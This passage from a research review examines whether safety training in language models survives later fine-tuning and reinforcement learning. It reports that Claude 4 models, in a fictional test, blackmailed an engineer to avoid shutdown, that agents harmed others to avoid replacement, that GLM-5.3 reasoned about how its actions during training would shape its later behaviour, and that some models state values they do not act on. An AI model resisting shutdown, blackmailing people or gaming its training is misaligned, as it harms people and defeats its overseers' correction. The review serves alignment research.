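They then tested models on five sets of harmful requests before and after training for mathematics or code. On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 25. The results varied somewhat, as can be seen in the largest set, which has 1,000 requests.

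| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base model | RLVR on mathematics, two versions | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, two versions | 9.9% | 27.5% and 50.3% |

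The largest improvements came from a base model that wasn't very safe to begin with. The instruction-tuned models became slightly more harmful on this set, and the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful responses rose by more than half. RLVR still reduced safety much less than supervised fine-tuning did, but other teams trained the supervised models on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

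The formula doesn't explain this difference either. It treats each prompt separately and predicts no change on harmful requests that earn no reward in mathematics training. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, which is how harmless examples did so much damage to refusals in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. Cho and colleagues used KL coefficients of 0.001 or less in their own runs, so a strong KL penalty isn't the explanation. RLVR may have done less damage because it trains a model on its own outputs and so tends to change it less, as Lambert found for on-policy training generally.

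### Rewarding good behaviour alongside other goals

Developers can also keep rewarding good behaviour while they train a model for other goals. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering. In these conversations, they rewarded the model for traits such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction.

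The new model outperformed a model given the same amount of standard training on 44 of 53 evaluations, and by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The difference was statistically significant on 33 evaluations, with 30 gains and 3 declines. The reward seems to have mattered more than the topics of the conversations. In another run the 5% came entirely from health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues used the original conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on a representative set of ten evaluations.

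The new model also refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of replies versus 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and in 2.7% versus 1.5% of everyday chats. Refusals don't account for all of the gain, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only prompts that neither model refused.

They then tested whether the trained-in safety persisted by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The table shows how far each score fell.

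| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model with beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model with beneficial-trait training. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the difference to the traits. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have produced the same resistance.

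A test with prompts used the fairer baseline. When both models were told to play a careless medical adviser, the standard model's score on a set of health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with beneficial-trait training fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. This suggests that the traits themselves help, but the test can't show that they survive further training, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

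### Replaying earlier lessons

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) uses simulations to isolate the effect of keeping old lessons in the training data. The simulated agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In certain situations, people always reward it for obeying the rule. The agent later moves to a sandbox that rewards it only for completing the task.

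Their idealized learner simply counts its lessons. After h lessons in conduct and n lessons in the sandbox, it breaks the rule with probability

(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

The agent breaks the rule half the time once it has had as many contrary lessons as original safety lessons, h. The first violation comes much sooner, because the small chances of a violation at each decision add up. If an evaluator checks one decision per contrary lesson, a violation becomes more likely than not after about √(2h × log 2) contrary lessons, which is 37 when h is 1,000. With 100 copies of the agent running at once, it takes only four. An agent can therefore cause harm early, even if it keeps most of its caution for a long time.

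A learner that forgets loses nearly all of this protection. If each new lesson moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards what was just rewarded, seven sandbox lessons are enough to reverse its conduct, however many conduct lessons came before.

Brennan and colleagues found the same contrast in small neural networks trained to predict which action the environment would reward. Each network had about 139 lessons per situation before it entered the sandbox. One network used *replay*, which means it trained on its whole history at every update, and it broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 sandbox lessons per situation. Networks that trained only on the latest lesson at each update broke it more than 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 sandbox lessons per situation.

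The 12% figure is close to the sandbox's share of all the lessons, 21 out of 160. Replay worked because it made the network average over its history, and it gave no special weight to good conduct. When the sandbox came first, the network with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds in the human environment. The network without replay fell below that rate in about 30 rounds. So replay would also preserve a model's bad habits, and developers would have to choose which part of its history to repeat.

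These networks have only two inputs, the stakes of the task and the stakes of the rule, so a large language model may not behave the same way. In language-model training, replay would mean mixing earlier safety examples into later stages, which resembles OpenAI's 5%. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment that would train an open language model with and without replay, in both orders.

### Models that reason about their own training

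A model may also influence what survives by anticipating how training will change it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report for the safety lab Apollo Research that this language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has also seen a model reason elaborately about tests and training by the end of a reinforcement learning run. GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a harmful goal could survive just as easily, because the updates have nothing to correct if a model does whatever earns reward during training. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training,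 not only in the finished model.

### What would settle the disagreement

Guo and colleagues saw refusals fall sharply after training on 100 harmless examples, while Plaut's agents kept most of their caution through a whole stage of training. The studies differ in the behaviour they measured, the training method, whether they used an anchor and how many weights they trained, so nobody can yet say which difference explains the results.

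The easiest first experiment would be to repeat Plaut's second stage without the anchor, and then with all the weights trained instead of just an adapter, stopping each run at the same gain in helpfulness. If the persistence ratio stayed near 0.84, caution about tools would be durable without the anchor or the adapter. If it fell towards zero, one or the other would explain most of the original result.

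Testing the same models on harmful requests would show whether some kinds of safe behaviour survive later training better than others. A refusal can depend on its first few words, whereas checking a patient's record before changing a dose involves a series of decisions, which might be harder for later training to remove. The tool tasks should also include some where acting carelessly succeeds more often, since the covariance formula predicts that caution will fade on those even if it lasts on the other tasks.

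OpenAI's result lacks one comparison run, in which a model given the same amount of standard reinforcement learning is then fine-tuned on the same bad medical advice. If that model's general misalignment score also fell by only about 0.08, the resistance would come from reinforcement learning in general, whereas a fall of about 0.36 would mean it came from the beneficial traits.

Researchers would learn more from each of these runs if they also counted how many safety examples it took to restore the original behaviour. A model that recovers after ten examples has probably kept its knowledge of what is dangerous and only stopped acting on it. If it needs thousands, it has lost the knowledge as well, and a developer would have to teach it again.

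## Does safety last longer when it is taught earlier?

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, a hundred harmless examples were enough to undo most of a model's refusals. One proposed remedy is to teach safety before the model becomes an assistant, during pretraining or midtraining. Post-training can't cover every situation, and in those it misses, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text. If developers add text that makes this fallback safer, later training might not change it.

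Anthropic's researchers came to this view while investigating why Claude 4 models, in a fictional test, sometimes threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that it happened mainly because nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, with no agents using tools. In their view, the model therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

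A model taught safety early could end up safer after later training for two reasons. It might lose its safety more slowly, or it might start out safer and lose safety just as fast. Only slower loss would mean that safety taught early lasts longer, and many published comparisons don't separate the two.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, about 9% of the pretraining text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the safe action or the harmful one.

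They then asked each model to choose between a safe and a harmful action in 4,174 situations. The harmful action always benefited the AI, for instance by avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Text about AI in training | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
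|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about safe AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the harmful action on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with safe documents. The second model kept its advantage, though the gap shrank from 36 points to 25 as the ordinary model improved.

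The benefit hardly depended on starting early. When Tice and colleagues added the safe documents only in the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time. The rate was 13.2% when they included such documents throughout base training, with about ten times as much synthetic text. After post-training, the model trained on documents about harmful AI was also safer than the ordinary model, which is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AIs they read about.

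OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a harder test of the same documents. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of safe documents, another on the same amount of harmful documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety data. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on safe and harmful documents had similar results, and both did better than the copy trained on neither. In tests of agents, the three copies did equally well on average.

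OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document may help by making AI safety more prominent in what the model has learned. That would also explain why the harmful documents helped in the earlier study. But it means a good score on questions close to the documents is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after long reinforcement learning.

### When in pretraining to begin

Even within pretraining, starting at the very beginning isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They added rewritten versions of harmful text and examples of refusals from the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Each model saw only safe text until then.

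With ordinary sampling, the models whose safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the best starting point was 20% to 60% according to the paper's summary, but 0% or 20% according to its description of the detailed results. With a search method that drops continuations the model itself expects to be unsafe, starting at the beginning worked best. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. It does show that starting earlier with more safety data can make a model less safe.

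*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of early safety training being lost more slowly. It compares a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had safety material in its pretraining with an ordinary counterpart. Both were reasonably safe after the same safety post-training. Fine-tuning on school mathematics then made the ordinary model much more willing to answer harmful requests, while the safety-pretrained model changed little, though it was also considerably less capable.

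Yet the same researchers could add much of this durability after pretraining. They had an ordinary model write responses to safety prompts and trained it to match the safety-pretrained model's probabilities for each token. After the same post-training and mathematics fine-tuning, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 5.0 percentage points for this model, compared with 11.6 for a model that had only the safety post-training. It also scored 48% on general tests, compared with 27% for the safety-pretrained model. A model can therefore acquire durable safety late if it gets the right training signal, though here that signal came from a model that had to learn safety in pretraining.

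The content of the early text also matters. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small world of invented drugs in which a model should explain a drug's effects but refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm. Removing every direct statement of which drug would cause a given harm from pretraining wasn't enough. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still gave harmful answers 43% of the time, because it could work them out from the safe facts. The rate was 2% when the pretraining text also included short judgements of whether each passage was safe. However, post-training used the same judgements, so it reinforced what the model had learned in pretraining.

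### Fine-tuning without safety data

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to reason about requests instead of training them on stories about AI. Their material shows the same reasoning for mathematics problems and harmful requests, covering what the user wants, which facts matter, what the consequences might be and how best to respond. The base model writes both the documents and the worked answers, and a judge model filters them. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on about 200 million tokens of this material, then fine-tuned them on about 10,000 examples, of which either half or none concerned safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

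| Model size | No midtraining, half safety data | No midtraining, no safety data | Midtraining, half safety data | Midtraining, no safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.2% | 26.3% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| 4 billion | 10.8% | 13.6% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| 8 billion | 12.6% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 5.1% |

The midtrained models were safer in every comparison, but only the smallest clearly lost less safety when the safety data was left out. Leaving it out made the 4-billion-parameter model 2.1 points less safe with midtraining and 2.8 points less safe without it. The largest model without midtraining became slightly safer. Most of the advantage of midtraining at these sizes therefore comes from making the models safer to begin with.

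Zhao and colleagues also midtrained models on Tice and colleagues' documents. When half of the later fine-tuning data was safety data, harmful requests to the 8-billion-parameter version succeeded 4.6% of the time. Without safety data, the rate was 18.0%, worse than the 11.6% for a model with no midtraining. This shows that the effect of early safety training can fade quickly, but it is a poor test of what the documents were designed to do, because they concern deception and power-seeking more than harmful requests, and the fine-tuning examples came from a different model.

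The results for reinforcement learning look stronger. The researchers used GRPO with 5,000 prompts, either a mixture of safety and general tasks or only general tasks with no safety reward. Dropping the safety tasks lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter base model, but by only 1.4 for the midtrained model. However, the base model had no earlier safety training to lose, so much of its shortfall may be safety that it would have learned from the mixed tasks. The midtrained model did keep the safety it had already learned, at least over this fairly short run.

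Zhao and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with midtraining on the same worked answers, but the two runs differed in how the model learned from the answers, not when. In both, they trained the base model on the answers and then tested it, with no other training before the test. Harmful requests succeeded 22.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 7.5% after midtraining. One difference between the methods is that midtraining makes the model predict every token, including the user's request, as in pretraining.

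### Teaching the reasons

The same distinction between stage and content applies to Anthropic's experiments. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave accordingly. They then taught the model to chat using a small, general set of conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other situations in the tests.

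One experiment tested whether the improvement would last by running reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model. Three had already been trained on constitution documents, and two of those also had extra fine-tuning on harmlessness or on questions about the model's values. Throughout reinforcement learning, these three kept their advantage over the version without the documents in blackmail-style tests, questions about the constitution and an automated assessment of behaviour.

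This reinforcement learning used tasks chosen to make the model more harmless, and the version trained without the documents also improved. The later training therefore reinforced the early lesson. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. Their result shows that early and late safety training can add up, but not how well the early lesson would last without that reinforcement.

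Training on conversations, without any early documents, also produced large improvements. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation, in situations much like the tests, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the best of these. Giving reasons seems to help at either stage.

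Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that reasons taught early can change what a model learns from later examples. They first trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

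A later experiment applied the method to a test in which an AI agent learns that it will be replaced. The documents explained why an AI shouldn't protect itself at others' expense, and the fine-tuning examples showed it following this principle in simple conversations. Harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with explicit reasoning, but without the documents, lowered it only to 48% and 14%. With far more of those examples, up to 80,000, Qwen3's rate came close to zero with or without the documents. The documents therefore made later training more efficient, but enough later training could replace them.

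### A lesson overturned by 164 examples

In all these cases, later training was consistent with the early lessons or didn't address them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when some of the later examples conflict with the early lessons. Their models act as clerks who assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A clerk can either follow a charter of fairness rules about skill, rest and whose turn it is, or pick the cheapest crew.

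The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters. The researchers midtrained it on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter or clerks who maximize profit, or on unrelated text. After basic instruction tuning, they fine-tuned each version on 8,192 assignments. In the standard set, the charter and profit always favoured the same crew, so the examples did not reveal the clerk's motive. In other sets, they replaced 164 assignments (2%) with cases where the two conflicted and the clerk chose one. The table shows how often each model followed the charter when it later had to choose.

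| Midtraining | No conflicting examples | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

With no conflicting examples, midtraining determined the model's motive. Adding 164 examples that favoured profit reduced the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%. With a billion tokens of charter documents instead of 190 million, the rate still fell to 17%. Among the smaller Gemma models, it fell to 9% in the one with 12 billion parameters and 5% in the one with 27 billion.

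The opposition was stronger than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of assignments fitted both motives, so every example that could distinguish them favoured profit. But most of the benefit of midtraining still disappeared when 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both.

In the formula for the best policy, the prior multiplies the odds of each action. If midtraining had set a fixed prior, the 164 conflicting examples should therefore have changed the odds by the same factor in every model. In the model with unrelated midtraining, they cut the odds of following the charter from 37:63 to 5:95, a factor of about 11. The same factor would have lowered the charter model's rate from 90% to about 45%, but the rate fell much further. The conflicting examples therefore seem to have weakened the early lesson as well as outweighing it. Most of these results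 come from a single training run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Baines and colleagues found more resistance when they repeated the model spec experiments by Li and colleagues with some of the fine-tuning examples replaced by opposite ones. When 2% of the examples were opposing, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining and from 44% to 65% without it. These increases were similar, at 25 and 21 points, so midtraining again made the model safer at the start but did not slow the loss of safety. At 20% opposing examples, the midtrained model was as harmful as the ordinary instruction-tuned model. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and reached that point only at 80%.

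### Knowing the rules and following them

In conversation, the charter model seemed unaffected by the 164 profit-favouring examples. Baines and colleagues quizzed it on the charter, asked how it would choose a crew, and posed general questions that set a rule against profit. It recalled the rules and endorsed them about as often as the model that still followed them. The difference showed only in the assignments it made. It also became sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more often as the fair choice became more expensive.

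Kutasov and colleagues had found a milder gap in models trained on constitution documents, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. But among the experimental models, those with better knowledge of the constitution also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. Stated values and behaviour may go together until later training rewards a model for acting against what it says, since such training can change its behaviour without changing its knowledge of the constitution.

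A developer who checks an early lesson only by asking the model about its values could therefore miss that the lesson had failed. The check also has to include situations in which following those values has a downside.

### Rules that no example demonstrates

The strongest argument for early teaching is that it could apply to situations for which developers have no examples. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models only on assignments in which the clerk follows the charter, leaving out any that depended on two of its seven rules. The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. On the other two, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

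Even this partial success relied on worked examples in the documents. In a separate test of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, after fine-tuning that was consistent with both motives, documents with examples raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules raised it to 37%.

In a second setting, an early lesson faded even though later training never contradicted it. The researchers invented a programming language called Python 4, described eight of its rules in midtraining documents and demonstrated only four of them in fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air applied the other four rules in 75% of test problems before fine-tuning and in 50% after 1,024 fine-tuning examples. Those examples never required the other four rules, just as training on coding tasks might never require caution about deleting files.

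Reinforcement learning weakened the charter lesson too. Baines and colleagues added the weight changes from midtraining to a finished Gemma 4 chat model, then trained it on assignments where both motives led to the same choice. After training on supervised examples, the charter version followed the charter 40% of the time and the control version 20%. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the charter version led by 8 points, and both versions usually chose profit. With reasoning, the charter version started with a moderate lead and lost a little of it. It often used the charter's rules to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew.

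The model evidently didn't follow the formula, under which a reward that treats two motives equally should leave their relative odds unchanged. Perhaps comparing prices is easier than applying seven rules in order, so a model rewarded only for the right answer drifts towards the easier method. If so, caution taught early could be lost whenever carelessness is an easier way to earn the same reward.

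### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether later training supports or opposes what the model learned earlier. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the values that the documents taught, and the advantage lasted. The charter model lost most of its advantage once the only informative examples opposed what it had been taught. Results are mixed when later training does neither. Zhao and colleagues found that safety lasted through general training, but OpenAI found that the effect of its documents disappeared in tests of agents.

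The tests and the early material can explain some of that remaining difference. Zhao and colleagues gave their models worked answers to harmful requests and then tested them on such requests. OpenAI used stories and articles about AI, then tested its models as agents doing work tasks. It also designed its post-training to imitate a real production process, whereas the GRPO runs used only 5,000 prompts. Early lessons seem to last best when they include examples of the behaviour and the tests resemble those examples, but developers need early lessons least in those cases.

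Model size is a weaker explanation, since the 164 examples had a similar effect on models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters. More midtraining helped only slightly. The choice of model can matter, as the two Qwen models showed, and the value being taught may matter too. Ordinary text contains many reasons not to blackmail people, but none to give a trading voyage to the crew with the most deferrals this quarter. Baines and colleagues chose an invented world to keep out the influence of ordinary text, so their result may exaggerate how easily a few examples would overturn a widely shared value.

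Experimenters could separate these explanations by teaching the same safety material to three copies of one model, one during pretraining, one in midtraining and one after instruction tuning. They would adjust the amount of material for each copy until all three were equally safe. Each copy would then go through four versions of the same long reinforcement learning run on agent tasks. Unsafe shortcuts would earn more reward than safe work in 0%, 0.1%, 2% or 10% of the tasks, depending on the version.

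If the copy taught safety during pretraining lost it more slowly than the others in every version, that would support the claim that early teaching makes safety last longer. If all three copies lost it equally fast, early teaching would be an efficient way to make a model safe but not a more lasting one, and developers could choose the cheapest stage. The early copy might also hold up when the reward didn't depend on safety, but fail as quickly as the others when unsafe shortcuts earned more reward. Early teaching would then be worth having, but developers would still have to find and fix the tasks that reward unsafe behaviour.

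The material should include both familiar and invented values, and some rules that no example demonstrates. The experimenters would have to score both what the agents say about their values and what they do in tasks where caution hurts performance.
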